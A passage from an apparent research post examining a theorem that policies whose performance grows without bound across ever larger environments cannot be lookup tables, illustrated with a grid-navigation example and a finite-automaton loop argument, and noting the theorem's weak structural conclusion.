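Altair also suggested ruling out tables by enlarging the environments instead of limiting the program's length. A theorem in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, written during a research fellowship at Dovetail, uses a similar idea. The paper considers a policy in a series of ever larger environments, each containing the previous one and all its goals. The policy's performance in the n-th environment is the sum of its success probabilities over every pair of starting state and goal. The policy is called robust if this sum grows quickly with n.

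The post defines a lookup table policy as a finite list of situations with an action for each, plus a default action d for everything else. Suppose the list has T entries. They can involve at most T combinations of starting state and goal, and each combination adds at most 1 to the total. In all the others, the policy just repeats the default action. So

$$\text{performance}_n(\text{table})\;\le\;T+\text{performance}_n(\text{always } d).$$

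T stays fixed as n grows, so a table's performance can't grow faster than that of a policy that always does the same thing. Any policy whose performance grows faster than that of every such constant policy is therefore not a table.

On a square grid with n rows and n columns, where the task is to get from any cell to any other or to stay put, there are $n^4$ combinations of start and target. A policy that always moves left passes through the target only when the target is in the same row as the start and not to its right, which happens in $n^2(n+1)/2$ cases. With n = 100, that is 505,000 out of 100 million. A table with a million entries that moves left in all other cases can succeed in at most about 1.5% of cases, and this share shrinks towards zero as the grid grows. A policy that compares its position with the target and moves closer succeeds every time. For any one grid, this is an ordinary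 argument about size, since a table that succeeded in every case with n = 100 would need more than 99 million entries.

The post assumes that a robust policy is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its history and goal one symbol at a time and chooses the action attached to the state it ends in. If the policy isn't a table, at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs. Some of those inputs have more symbols than the machine has states, so the machine must revisit a state while reading them, which forms a loop. Going round the loop any number of extra times leads to the same action. The post concludes that a robust policy has at least two such loops, one for each action. The loops need not be separate. For example, a machine that tracks only whether its input's length is odd or even needs just one loop of two states.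 A similar result holds for pushdown automata, which also have an unlimited stack of memory.

So the machine must treat infinitely many inputs alike because of some repeating pattern, and must do this for at least two different actions. This requires some structure, but very little. A policy that goes left whenever its input begins with 0 and right whenever it begins with 1 has the required loops, and so does one that looks up the first ten symbols in a table and ignores the rest. Like a size argument, the theorem excludes a table with a separate row for every case but does not exclude the hybrids. Its premise, that performance keeps growing without end, is also harder to check than a program's length, because any real test stops at some finite environment. A language model with a fixed limit on the length of its input also has only finitely many possible inputs.
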